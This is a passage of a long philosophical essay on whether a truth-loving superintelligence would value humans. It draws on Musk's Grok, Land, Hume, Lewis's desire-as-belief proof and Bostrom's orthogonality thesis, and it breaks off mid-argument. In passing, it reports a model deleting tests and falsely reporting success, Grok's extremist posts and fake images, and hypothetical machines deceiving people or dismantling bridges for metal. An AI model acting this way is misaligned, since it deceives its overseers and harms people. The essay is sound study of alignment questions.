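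Musk expects that testing his AI against physics will keep it truthful. He wants to use reinforcement learning to reward the model for results that work in the real world. If a rocket design contains a mistake, for example, the rocket blows up, whatever the designer believed. Patel replied that an AI could get the physics right and still lie to people about what it had done. Musk agreed that people want more from an AI than knowledge of what is physically real, but he considered that knowledge "a very big deal".

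A paperclip maximizer would pass Musk's physical tests too, since it needs rockets that work. Such tests reward a machine for having true beliefs, and it may come to value them only as a means. In Musk's favour, evolution presumably favoured ancestors with useful knowledge, yet many people love learning things they will never use. Training across all the sciences might similarly lead a machine to value truth for its own sake, though working rockets would not show that it did. Musk also hopes for "debuggers" that would trace a mistake or an attempted deception to its origin inside the model, and these would help if they worked.

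Patel also brought up the physicists who made discoveries under the Nazis and the Soviets. People can evidently seek the truth in physics and still serve a terrible government. Musk answered that these physicists couldn't escape the system, and that the Nazis had put the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun on death row for wanting to go to the moon instead of making weapons. The Gestapo did arrest von Braun in 1944, but it released him after about two weeks, and he went back to work on his rockets, which concentration camp prisoners were building in conditions that killed thousands. Musk may be right that many of these scientists didn't believe in the regimes they lived under, but they still worked for them.

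### Being interesting to a superintelligence

Many things besides humans are more interesting than rocks. Patel asked whether humans would be as interesting as whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that variety matters as well as quantity, and that extra copies of the same robot would add little. Patel answered that the AI could make a million different kinds of robot. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk and Other Recent Elon Musk Things* that a mind trying to get as much as it can of something will compare humans with every other use of the same resources, not just with an empty Mars.

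Satisfying curiosity takes a lot of resources. Plato's Socrates expected a love of learning to draw desire away from money, but a machine that loved learning might want the whole Earth for telescopes and computers. Musk's best answer is that keeping humans would take few resources. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, so a machine that could work anywhere in the solar system would give up almost nothing by leaving us the planet. Even a slight interest in people might be reason enough to do so. This answer is less reassuring for the years before the machine can leave, when the Earth's land and power stations are nearly all it has.

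The argument also gives an AI more reason to preserve the human species than to preserve any particular person. A biologist who studies how mice develop doesn't need every mouse. An AI that wanted to see how humanity turned out could keep a few thousand people and still learn most of what it wanted to know.

A mind can also find something interesting without wishing it well. In July 2025, Hetzner's *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* reported Musk's remark that he would still want to be there to see that happen. A machine with this kind of curiosity about people might find a war more informative than decades of peace.

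Patel observed that humans try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk answered that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them instead. Out of scientific interest, scientists also kept chimpanzees in laboratories for decades and infected them with hepatitis and HIV, because the animals are so similar to us. Many of the people who campaigned to get them out did so because they cared about chimpanzees.

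A defender of Musk can reply that a caged chimpanzee doesn't behave like a wild one, so a machine that wanted to know how humanity would develop on its own would have a reason to leave us alone. This argument works for some questions, but others need experiments, and a maximally curious mind would want those answers too. An observer determined not to interfere also wouldn't help us, even to stop an epidemic.

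Zvi notes that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere. Musk could reply that a curious mind wants rich answers rather than easy ones. But that mind's goal would be to observe interesting things, not to understand the universe, and Zvi accuses Musk of switching between these goals.

### Truth as one goal among many

Even a sincere desire for truth is only one of the final goals a mind could have. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine wants only one narrow kind of truth, while Musk's AI is supposed to be curious about everything. If there are moral truths, Musk's AI would investigate them for their own sake, so it is more likely than a paperclip maximizer to discover what is right. But it might be curious about what is right only in the way it is curious about what happens inside a black hole, without wanting to act on the answer.

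Musk doesn't rely on curiosity alone. He told Patel he would instruct Grok not to forget to "expand human consciousness", and he told The Economist that people should try to make sure AI cares about humanity and wants us to be happy. If designers have to add these values separately, the values don't follow from a love of truth.

### Teaching an AI to lie

Musk illustrates the danger of lies with HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL had orders to take the astronauts to a monolith without letting them learn what it was. As Musk tells it, HAL concluded that it had to deliver them dead. Zvi draws a different lesson, that HAL did what it was instructed to do rather than what people wanted. Arthur C. Clarke's novel partly supports Musk, because in it HAL breaks down over a conflict between truth and concealment. A novel isn't evidence about real machines, but researchers have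 trained language models on false answers and tested how they behaved afterwards.

Machines can learn to lie without anyone intending it. Patel gives the example of a model that is rewarded for solving programming problems and learns that it can delete the test and report success. If Musk is right that lying corrupts an AI, designers shouldn't teach it to lie. But a machine that had never lied could still do harm, such as dismantling a city for its metal, even if it announced its plans beforehand.

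### Grok's conduct

Musk's company built Grok to be truth-seeking, so Grok's record is some evidence about the method. The SpaceX filing defines truth seeking and soon afterward cites Grok's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written by experts. A good score means the model can answer difficult questions correctly, which a dishonest model could also do.

In May 2025, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. In July, Grok praised Hitler in public posts after xAI had instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. xAI apologised and said that a faulty update had made Grok echo extremist posts on X, Musk's social network. The filing nevertheless describes access to X as making Grok better at seeking the truth.

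Early in 2026, the Greek news site Liberal.gr, citing TechCrunch and The Verge, reported that people had used Grok to make more than a million sexualised images, including fake pictures of real women and of minors. An anonymous former employee said that safety was dead at xAI. Another anonymous source said that Musk was trying to make the model less restrained because he regards safety as a form of censorship. According to Zvi, Musk responded to the departure of the company's safety team by saying that such teams are powerless and that safety is everyone's job.

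Musk could fairly say that the Hitler posts were failures to seek the truth, and so don't count against seeking it. This defence doesn't work for the images, because a model can make a fake picture on request without believing anything false, and so even a perfect concern for accuracy wouldn't give it a reason to refuse. We can't learn from either case how a mind that really loved truth would behave, since there is little reason to think that Grok is one.

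### Land on intelligence for its own sake

Musk told Patel that it will be a good thing if intelligence continues, ideally with humans included. The British philosopher Nick Land doesn't ask for humans to be included. In posts on his blog, *Xenosystems*, he starts from AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that machines with very different goals would all find it useful to survive, acquire resources and improve themselves. Land claims that these drives are the only real final goals. He says nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating a useful means. He considers the drive to become more intelligent the greatest of these, and argues that a mind that follows it will outcompete any mind that serves an outside purpose.

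A defender of the orthogonality thesis will say that Land mistakes a means for an end, as a miser does with money. Pollack explains in *Of Machines and Monkeys* that the defender must then say what belongs at the top of the hierarchy of goals, and why. Land thinks that any mind that reflects seriously will question its original goals, and that refusing to question them is choosing to stay stupid. *Book review*, a former Machine Intelligence Research Institute employee's essay on the *Xenosystems* collection, partly agrees, arguing that people's values apply to the actual universe only after thought has developed and changed them, so it makes little sense to demand that intelligence serve those values exactly as they are. The essay adds that more technical versions of orthogonality are mostly about artificial minds rather than people.

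Land's history of goals doesn't support his conclusion. Curiosity may have begun as a means of survival, but explorers have died for it, so a goal can conflict with the purpose it first served. His argument from competition is also incomplete, because a paperclip maximizer would improve its own intelligence too, in order to make more paperclips later. It could put off making paperclips until it had no rivals left, and until then it would compete just as hard as a mind that cared only about intelligence.

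The mind Land describes, which wants only to become more intelligent, is a coherent possibility. Bostrom can accept it as another combination of intelligence and goals that his thesis allows. Such a mind would care no more about people than the paperclip maximizer does. Land admits that humans may be doomed, but he treats objections to this outcome as expressions of fear rather than arguments. He is right that a theory can be both frightening and true, but he gives people no reason to want this outcome. In his polemic *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (Triple Ampersand, 2025), the philosopher Reza Negarestani charges that positions like Land's are immune to reasons. The charge is fair at least where Land responds to an objection by explaining the psychology of the person who raised it.

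### Intellectual virtues and moral virtues

Musk's curious machine may lack traits people admire in an inquirer, such as honesty, fairness to the evidence and humility. Virtue epistemologists, who explain knowledge and good inquiry through the character of the inquirer, disagree about whether these traits are moral virtues. If they are, a mind whose love of truth included them would already be partly good.

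Linda Zagzebski argues in *Virtues of the Mind* (1996) that intellectual virtues are a kind of moral virtue. On her account, any virtue combines a motive with reliable success in achieving its aim. A generous person wants to help others and does help them, and an open-minded person wants the truth and gives unfamiliar ideas a fair hearing in order to find it. Zagzebski also thinks the two kinds of virtue depend on each other. An honest person must be careful about what she believes, or she will sincerely pass on falsehoods. Envy and pride also make people worse at inquiry.

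In *The Inquiring Mind* (2011), Jason Baehr treats intellectual virtues as character traits rooted in a love of knowledge. He thinks whether they are also moral virtues depends on how broadly we define "moral". If moral virtues are concerned with the good of others, a private love of understanding is not a moral virtue, but a willingness to share what one knows could be both a moral and an intellectual one.

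This narrower sense is what matters to anyone living alongside a superintelligence. From 1932 to 1972, the United States Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men in Alabama who had syphilis, to record how the disease progressed untreated. Its doctors told the men that they were receiving treatment, and withheld penicillin after it had become the standard cure. Even if one of these doctors weighed all the evidence fairly and was humble enough about his theories to admit his mistakes readily, which is a generous assumption given the history, he still let the men die.

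He would not have been honest with the men. His lies served the research, because men who knew the truth would have looked for treatment elsewhere. A love of truth gives a mind a reason not to deceive itself, but it can also give that mind a reason to deceive others.

Zagzebski could reply that this doctor wasn't really fair or humble, since he didn't take the men seriously as people who knew things. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) supports such a reply. She argues that when prejudice makes someone give a speaker too little credit, he misses evidence and also wrongs the speaker, so the virtue that corrects this is both intellectual and moral. A machine with that virtue would believe people who told it they were in pain. But believing them wouldn't be enough to make it good, since a torturer usually believes that his victim is in pain.

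People would be safer with a machine that also wanted them to understand things. The SpaceX filing comes close to this goal when it describes Musk's mission as enabling humanity to understand the universe. In the interview, he spoke only of understanding it. As Zvi points out, the goal requires humans only if they are the ones who must understand. A machine with that goal would need to keep some of us alive and would have a reason not to deceive us. It might still treat us harshly, like a schoolmaster who beats his pupils because he wants them to learn.

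## Humean arguments that intelligence leaves goals open

Musk wants designers to give a machine its love of truth, so he evidently doesn't expect intelligence alone to produce it. Hume claimed more generally that no amount of reasoning can give anyone a goal. Later in the same book, he questioned how anyone could deduce what ought to be from what is. People who write about artificial minds often treat these two separate claims as one, but the claim about goals matters much more for the paperclip machine.

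### Reason and the passions

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He thinks reason can work out how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, and learn from experience what causes what, but action also requires a "passion", by which he means any desire or aversion, including a mild one. A merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to pay what he owes. Similarly, the fact that frost kills tomatoes affects what people do only if they care about tomatoes or something that depends on them.

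Hume argues that reason can't start an action by itself, and infers that it can't hold a passion back either. Only an opposing impulse can stop a passion, and if reason could produce one, it could also start an action by itself. He therefore says that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume also argues that passions can't conflict with the truth because, unlike beliefs, they don't represent anything. A passion can go wrong only through a false belief that comes with it, as when someone fears a thing that doesn't exist or chooses a means that won't work. If a man longs for a fruit and learns that it tastes foul, his longing stops. But a passion that involves no such mistake isn't contrary to reason. Hume says this is true even of preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, or choosing his own ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness,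 so extreme kindness is no more rational than extreme selfishness.

People seem to behave better when they stop and think. Hume explains this by arguing that some passions, such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. On his view, when someone cools down and decides not to hit his brother, a calm passion has overcome a violent one. If Hume is right, thinking things over helps people because they already have decent instincts. A machine without those instincts could think for any length of time without becoming more restrained.

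Hume's arguments have gaps. Anger does seem to be about something, since people are usually angry with somebody for something that person did. And even if a passion can't be true or false, a belief might still produce one. A blush isn't true or false, but a woman may blush on learning that her colleagues have read her diary. Hume could reply that she blushes because she already cares what they think. But he also holds that people learn what causes what only from experience, so he can't consistently rule out in advance that some belief could create a new desire in some mind.

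The same view of causes supports the weaker claim that we cannot rule out a mind that knows what is right but has no motivation to do it, even if human minds are not like that. This claim is enough for the paperclip machine. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume writes that it is "one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it". He argues that philosophers who think right and wrong bind every rational mind would have to show a necessary connection between seeing what is right and willing it, even in minds that are immensely different from one another. He thinks nobody could show this by reasoning alone.

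### "Is" and "ought"

The passage on "is" and "ought" is a single paragraph at the end of the same section. Hume remarks that writers on morality begin by describing what is the case about God or human affairs, and then suddenly start saying what ought to be the case. He asks them to explain how the second kind of statement could follow from the first. Later philosophers turned his request into the rule that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that are only about what is.

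A paperclip machine's files might record that taking a bridge apart for its metal will drown 300 people, and how much each of them will suffer. By Hume's rule, it doesn't follow that the machine ought to leave the bridge alone. That conclusion requires another premise, such as that nobody ought to drown people to get metal.

This rule about "is" and "ought" doesn't entail that reason moves no one. A list of facts that never mentions tigers doesn't entail that there is a tiger behind the door, but there may be one, and anyone who opens the door will find out. Similarly, there might be truths about what ought to be done that minds discover without deducing them from other facts, and those truths might move whoever discovered them. Then the rule would hold, but Hume's claim about motives would be false.

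Intelligence could leave goals open even if the rule against deducing an "ought" from facts failed. Suppose "what ought to be done" meant "what produces the most pleasure". A machine could then deduce what ought to be done from facts about pleasure without wanting to do it.

The gap between "is" and "ought" rules out one way of learning moral truths, which is to infer them from science. It doesn't show that a knowledgeable machine could be indifferent to morality.

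Hume argues that morality influences what people do, that reason alone can't, and that moral rules are therefore not conclusions of reason. This argument assumes his claim that reason alone can't influence what people do, so it can't be further evidence for that claim. He also offers examples that don't depend on it. In one, an acorn falls from an oak, and the sapling grows until it kills the parent tree. Hume says the relations are the same as when a child murders a parent, yet nobody thinks the sapling has done wrong. One objection is that the child knows whom he is killing. Hume answers that a will is only a different cause of the same relations, but this seems to overlook that the murderer's knowledge of his victim is itself a relation that the sapling lacks.

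His other example is more persuasive. He asks the reader to examine a deliberate murder from every side and look for the fact that makes it vicious. He thinks she will find motives and thoughts, but no vice until she looks into herself and finds a feeling of disapproval. Hume compares vice to colour and heat, which philosophers of his day placed in the mind rather than in objects. If he is right, a machine that studied the drowning of 300 people and felt no disapproval wouldn't have overlooked anything about the drowning. It would also know that people disapprove of it, but only as a fact about people.

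### Mackie on facts that motivate by themselves

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), J. L. Mackie uses Plato's Form of the Good to illustrate what moral facts would be like if they could motivate people without any help from desire. Anyone who knew the Form would know what to do and want to do it, whatever he had wanted before. Ordinary facts motivate people only with the help of a desire. A bridge's ability to bear ten tonnes matters to a lorry driver who wants to cross it, but not to someone who is staying at home. Mackie thinks that facts that could motivate people by themselves would be unlike anything else in the universe, and that people would need a special faculty to detect them. He concludes that no such facts exist, and that ordinary moral claims, which presuppose them, are false.

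Cuneo's comparison with reasons for belief suggests that oddness is not a strong reason to disbelieve in moral facts. But Mackie's doubt still poses a difficulty for anyone who hopes that a machine will become good by learning those facts. If moral facts don't motivate by themselves, they are much less odd, but the machine can learn them all and keep making paperclips. If they do, someone has to explain how learning a fact could motivate every possible mind. A Kantian would avoid this choice by saying that the motivation comes from the mind's own reasoning, not from the fact.

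### Lewis's proof about desire and belief

Some of Hume's opponents think that beliefs about what is good are an exception, because they can motivate action as desires do. David Lewis's *Desire as Belief* (1988) uses mathematics to attack one version of this idea. It begins with an example in which your department has to fill a job. One candidate is an old friend and good company, and the other is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for the unpleasant one, against all your desires, because you believe that appointing him would be good.

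Lewis answers that "desire" can cover any state that moves people, so some desire must have moved you. His opponent must then say that this desire was also a belief, or at least that the belief necessarily brought the desire with it. Lewis expresses this view as an equation. Let A be the claim that an act is done and G the claim that it is good. P(G) is how confident a mind is that the act is good, and V(A) is how much it wants the act done, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The thesis Lewis calls Desire as Belief is that V(A) = P(G) in every rational mind.

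He takes his measure of desire from a standard form of decision theory:

V(A) = Σ P(w | A) × u(w)

Here w is one complete way the world might be, u(w) is how much the mind values w, and P(w | A) is how likely w is, given that the mind does A. V(A) is therefore the average value of the worlds in which the mind does A, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose the act is a town council closing an old bridge. The mind thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the council will close it and a 0.4 chance that closing it would be good, and it treats these as independent. V(A) starts at 0.4, as the equation requires. Then a reliable friend tells the mind that either the council is closing the bridge or closing it would be good, and says nothing else.

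| Possibility | Before | After learning "A or G" |
|---|---|---|
| Done and good | 0.20 | 0.286 |
| Done but not good | 0.30 | 0.429 |
| Not done but good | 0.20 | 0.286 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 0 |

The friend's claim rules out the bottom row. The other three rows had a total probability of 0.7, so the mind divides each by 0.7 to make them add up to 1. P(G) rises to 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.57. But V(A) depends only on the two rows in which the council closes the bridge, and these are still in the proportion of 2 to 3. V(A) therefore stays at 0.4, and the equation is now false.

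The mind has become more confident that closing the bridge would be good, but only because it has ruled out one case in which the bridge stays open. It has learned nothing about what would happen if the council closed the bridge, so it has no reason to want the closure more.

Lewis gave a general proof in a second paper in 1996. J. Robert G. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, sets out the steps:

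1. Suppose the mind learns A. V(A) was already an average over worlds where A is true, so it stays the same.
2. P(G) changes to P(G | A), the probability that the act is good given that it is done.
3. If the equation holds both before and after, P(G | A) must equal P(G). The act's being done can never be evidence about whether it is good.
4. Learning "A or G" destroys this independence. In the example, P(G | A) is still 0.4, while P(G) has risen to 0.57.

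In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) say that a mind committed to the equation would be "epistemically paralysed", because it couldn't change its beliefs in the normal way without violating it. They add that requiring only near-equality doesn't help, since the two sides can differ greatly.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The mind's degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability, and it learns by ruling out possibilities and rescaling the rest.
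- Any claim with some initial probability could be the whole of what it learns, even a claim as strange as "A or G".
- It never changes how much it values each complete way the world might be.
- V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be, rather than what A would cause.
- G is the same claim throughout.
- All four possibilities in the table start with some probability.

### Replies to Lewis

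The simplest reply changes the equation slightly. In "Defending Desire-as-Belief" (1989), Huw Price proposed that desire should match the mind's confidence that the act is good given that it is done. In the example, P(G | A) and V(A) are both 0.4 before and after the friend speaks. This seems to be what Hume's opponent should have said, because people who wonder whether to want something are asking how good it would be if it happened. Lewis's proof doesn't apply to this version. As Hájek and Pettit explain, Price splits the original equation into the conditional one and the requirement that G be independent of A, and he attributes the contradiction to that requirement.

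Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes a similar view, that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness. He thinks this is consistent with decision theory and that Hume's followers and opponents should both accept it. Robert Williams points out a drawback, which is that Broome's version ties desire to beliefs about the goodness of complete outcomes, while Hume's opponents usually want to say something about simpler beliefs too, such as the belief that giving this money to charity is good.

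Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, suggest measuring desire with causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would bring about, not by how good the news of it would be. These can differ. If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, then somebody else did, but if Oswald hadn't shot him, Kennedy would probably have lived. When a mind learns that an act is done, the act's causal value may change, so the first step of Lewis's proof no longer holds. Robert Williams argues that if a mind is already certain how events depend on one another, the two ways of valuing acts agree and the contradiction comes back. He finds one version of causal decision theory that avoids the contradiction, but argues that it has other faults.

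Byrne and Hájek also consider restricting Lewis's result to hyper-idealised agents. This may exempt human beings, but a superintelligence would presumably be closer to the ideal, so the result might still apply to it.

Bradley and List (2009) argue in *Desire-as-belief revisited* that the trouble comes from mixing facts with values. The equation can still hold if the mind learns only plain facts, such as how the council voted, and treats them as independent of what is good. The friend's "A or G" isn't a plain fact, because it is partly about what is good. After hearing it, the mind should treat the closing of the bridge as evidence against its being good, since learning of the closing would lower the probability of G from 0.57 to 0.4. Bradley and List think such a mind may reasonably want the act less once it learns that the act is done, whereas Lewis assumes it can't. They conclude that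 Lewis's argument is valid only in cases where one of its premises is implausible.

Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, expectation, and invariance*, also make a more technical objection, that this assumption of Lewis's conflicts with the standard version of the decision theory he was using. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, likewise says that the proof depends on a demonstrably false assumption.

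Hájek and Pettit offer another way out, which is to let the claim that G stands for change with the mind's own beliefs and desires. Lewis had anticipated this and thought it too easy, because nothing would then make G the claim that the act is *objectively* good. Hájek and Pettit reply that several respectable moral theories make goodness depend on the judge. That may save the equation, but it gives no argument against the paperclip machine, which could then be correct in judging that paperclips are good.

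Most of this dispute doesn't affect the paperclip machine. If u(w) is the number of paperclips in world w, then V(A) is the number the machine expects if act A is done, and its desires obey the rules of decision theory whatever it believes about goodness. The replies to Lewis suggest that a mind *can* consistently want things in proportion to how good it expects them to be, but ruling out the machine would require showing that every rational mind *must* do so. A preprint of Bradley and Stefánsson's paper makes a similar point, that both Humeans and anti-Humeans might want some version of the equation to be true.

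### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis applies Hume's idea to every possible mind. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. "Orthogonal" means "at right angles", like the two axes, so an agent's intelligence can change without its final goals changing, and vice versa.

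The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. Bostrom says that a very simple mind may not have enough memory for a very complicated goal, and that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

He warns against generalising from humans to all minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem about as different as two people can be, but their brains would look nearly identical even under a microscope. Compared with the full range of possible minds, theirs are very similar. So even if every brilliant human had also been kind, we could infer little from this about minds that evolution didn't produce.

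Bostrom uses Hume's theory of motivation to support his thesis that intelligence leaves goals open. If beliefs never motivate by themselves, then no belief that comes with intelligence can by itself give a mind a goal. The thesis could still hold if Hume is wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves, because other desires might override those beliefs, or a mind might be arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring them. People might also build a system too alien to have anything clearly like beliefs or desires.

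Any one of these would be enough. The possibility of overriding desires is probably the hardest to rule out, because nearly everyone agrees that people sometimes see a reason to act but do something else. McDowell could object, since he thinks that a full view of what a situation requires silences competing reasons. Bostrom could reply that a machine can be intelligent without such a full view.

All three are ways the thesis could be true. Bostrom calls his argument for the thesis brief, and he doesn't try to show that any of the three describes a real mind.

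### Future-Tuesday indifference

Bostrom separates intelligence from rationality, so the paperclip machine can be intelligent even if, as a critic might say, its goal is too absurd for it to be fully rational. He uses an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, in which a man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except those on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He has no belief about Tuesdays that explains this, and when a Tuesday arrives he minds the pain as much as anybody would.

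Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Hume would presumably have said that it involves no false belief and so isn't contrary to reason. Bostrom doesn't take sides, and says only that the man isn't necessarily unintelligent. He may be excellent at predicting, planning and finding means to his ends, even if he misses some objective reason that a fully rational person would see. The paperclip machine could miss the same kind of reason and still be very good at getting metal.

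The example isn't perfect, because the man's preferences could cost him money. Suppose he needs a painful operation and books it for next Tuesday. When the day comes, he pays to postpone it to the following Tuesday, because he doesn't mind pain on a future Tuesday, and he could go on paying every week. If he also wanted to suffer as little as possible over his whole life, his indifference would make him very bad at it. So strange attitudes can make a mind less competent at some goals. But a machine that gave suffering on Tuesdays no weight, even on Tuesdays, would be just as odd as Parfit's man and would never pay to change its plans.

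Bostrom cares about intelligence because he wants to predict what powerful systems will do. If a machine's plan would destroy a city's bridges, the city needs to know whether the machine can carry it out, and being told that the plan is irrational doesn't help.

### Armstrong's defence

Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* gives the fullest defence of the thesis. It opens by observing that brilliant scientists have had very different characters. Darwin was humane, Newton was vindictive, and Shirō Ishii, a Japanese army microbiologist, ran lethal experiments on prisoners. This is weak evidence, since Armstrong hand-picked the examples and all of them are human. He says only that they hint at his conclusion.

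Armstrong concedes that the orthogonality thesis, "taken literally, is false". An agent whose goal is to be much less efficient won't remain efficient, and no agent could use a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down. He defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

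Armstrong's argument starts from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that learns to collect as much reward as possible. Whoever specifies the reward can tie it to any measurable outcome, such as the number of paperclips produced. No computer could run AIXI, but Armstrong imagines asking such an agent to design a smaller one that could exist in our world and would serve the same goal. It would presumably succeed, which would show that an intelligent agent with that goal is possible.

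He then lists what someone who denies the thesis has to accept. For at least one goal, there can be no efficient way to pursue it. A human society with a million years and vast resources would fail to design one, even if a powerful being threatened to destroy everyone unless the society succeeded. The society also could not achieve the goal through its own efforts. This last consequence is the hardest to believe, because a frightened enough society could surely get its best engineers to work effectively on a goal like making paperclips.

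But the engineers would make paperclips only as a means to survive. Armstrong answers this by putting the threat and the threatened agent inside one machine. One part checks on the paperclips and punishes the other when there are too few. The whole machine then behaves like a paperclip maximizer, even though the part that does the thinking aims only to avoid punishment. Some philosophers will deny that this machine has paperclips as a final goal, but that makes little difference to the people whose bridge it would use to make them.

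Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for superintelligent machines. One, which he calls incompleteness, is that there are large categories of goals no human-designed superintelligence could have. The other, which he calls convergence, is that all such machines would end up with one of a small set of goals. He thinks convergence is very unlikely, because designers who saw it coming would do everything they could to prevent it, and they would have to fail every time. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The joke depends on how narrow a chess program is, and a defender of convergence can reply that nobody expects morality from a machine that knows only chess, and that the question is about a machine that understands hunger.

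Armstrong's best argument that the thesis holds for superintelligence concerns oracles, machines that do nothing except answer questions accurately. Suppose an oracle could predict the consequences of any decision. Somebody could connect it to an ordinary AI that wanted paperclips, which could ask about each possible plan and choose the one that produced the most. Together they would make a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. So anyone who denies the thesis seems committed to saying that nobody can build such an oracle.

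A moral realist might accept this and say that a machine able to foresee everything would understand suffering well enough to care, and so would refuse to help. But she would then have to explain why the ability to predict can't exist without the concern. Armstrong deliberately sets moral realism aside and asks what engineers could build. This won't satisfy someone who thinks moral truths motivate every mind that understands them, but she would still need to say which step of the construction would fail.

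### Possible minds and likely minds

A house with nine bedrooms could have one bathroom, but a buyer who hears about the nine bedrooms will expect more. The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and people often use it as if it settled what to expect. The word itself encourages this, because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Three different claims go by the same name:

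| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| High intelligence can go with almost any final goal. | A workable design, or good reason to think that nothing prevents one |
| A superintelligence that people actually build may well have harmful goals. | Evidence about how people build and train such systems |
| How intelligent a mind is tells us nothing about its goals. | Evidence that very intelligent minds are no more likely than others to have any particular goal |

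Bostrom and Armstrong argue mainly for the claim about possibility, which gives almost no support to the other two claims. Most developers want to avoid building a machine that would kill them, and this alone could make decent goals common. A machine might also be unable to learn to model social life without developing something like social feelings. Both suggestions are compatible with the thesis, since a paperclip maximizer would still be possible.

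Armstrong treats the thesis mainly as a warning to designers that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, so they have to put in the goals they want. People have reason to worry about a particular machine if they think its designers are fairly likely to get this wrong.

### If moral truths did motivate

Bostrom's thesis allows for moral facts that move everyone who fully understands them, since an intelligent mind might not understand them. Some critics reply that this concedes a great deal. Their argument goes as follows:

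1. There are moral truths, and understanding them motivates whoever does so.
2. These truths shape how people behave, so nobody can predict people well without understanding them.
3. A machine whose plans affect people has to predict them well, because they will try to stop it if they object.
4. So any machine competent enough to carry out a plan that harms people will understand the moral truths, and they will move it not to.

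If this were right, a machine could still count grains of sand on an empty beach, but a very intelligent machine couldn't aim to dismantle our cities. Much of Bostrom's graph would be empty, including the part that worries people most.

The second premise is doubtful. To predict what people will do, a machine needs to know what they *believe* is right. An atheist can accurately predict when her devout neighbours will fast, even though she shares none of their beliefs about God. The critic might answer that moral beliefs are harder to predict than fasts because people apply them to new situations, and that only someone who saw the point of kindness could tell what a kind person would do next. That would be a serious reply if no mind could learn to make such predictions in another way.

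The third premise holds only while people are strong enough to threaten the machine. A machine that could defend itself against anything people might do wouldn't have to predict exactly what they would try. The conclusion also needs the moral motive to be stronger than the desire for metal, so Bostrom's point about overriding desires applies again. Still, the critics are right that if Bostrom grants that motivating moral facts exist, he has to add that a mind can be superintelligent about people without understanding those facts, or can understand them and be moved more strongly by something else.

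### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did more than almost anyone to spread the worry about paperclip machines. But in the late 1990s he wanted people to build a superintelligence as quickly as possible. He explained why in a series of autobiographical posts in 2008, including "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth". He had reasoned that if some things are really worth doing, a superintelligence would find out what they are and do them, and that if nothing is, nobody would lose anything whatever the machine did.

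This argument assumes every step from knowledge to conduct except the existence of objective values. It tries to avoid that assumption by claiming that if there are no objective values, nothing is at stake. But people who found no objective values would still care whether their children lived.

Yudkowsky says he gave up this view in the early 2000s, when he stopped picturing a superintelligence as a wise person and began to think of it as a process that steers the world towards some target. Such a process has no separate part that could evaluate the target and reject it as unworthy. That fits Hume's view of reason, though a Kantian would say that it leaves out the part of the mind in dispute.

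On Yudkowsky's later view, some things are right and others are wrong. A paperclip maximizer could know exactly what is right, and agree with us about it, but still do whatever led to the most paperclips. In the fable "Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps" (2008), he imagines creatures who care only about making heaps with the correct number of pebbles. The correct numbers are all primes, although the creatures never describe them that way. Some of them are sure that a sufficiently intelligent machine would make only correct heaps. A human reader can see that such a machine might work out which heaps the creatures would approve of but have no interest in making them.

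The fable succeeds in making the pebble sorters' confidence feel mistaken, and it may well describe our own confidence about machines. But it presents human morality as another local preoccupation, like a taste for prime numbers. A moral realist will say that pain matters in a way that the size of a heap of pebbles doesn't, and that a mind that understood pain would have discovered something the pebble sorters never did.

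## Whether a mind could discover moral truth, and whether that truth would favour humans

If pain matters in a way that heaps of pebbles don't, a mind needs some way to find this out. No instrument measures the badness of pain. Philosophers who believe in moral knowledge usually say that people get it by intuition, by making their judgements cohere, or by noticing what pleasure and pain are like. A machine might be able to use only some of these methods. Different methods might also lead it to different conclusions about whether people are worth keeping.

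### Intuition and the comparison with mathematics

Anyone who follows Euclid's proof can see, without any experiment, that there can be no largest prime number. Moral intuitionists think people grasp basic moral truths in a similar way. On their view, someone who understands what it is to torture a child for fun can see that it is wrong. If they are right, a machine that was better at mathematics than any human might be better at ethics too.

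A popular argument against the orthogonality thesis develops this idea, often with the help of Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays:

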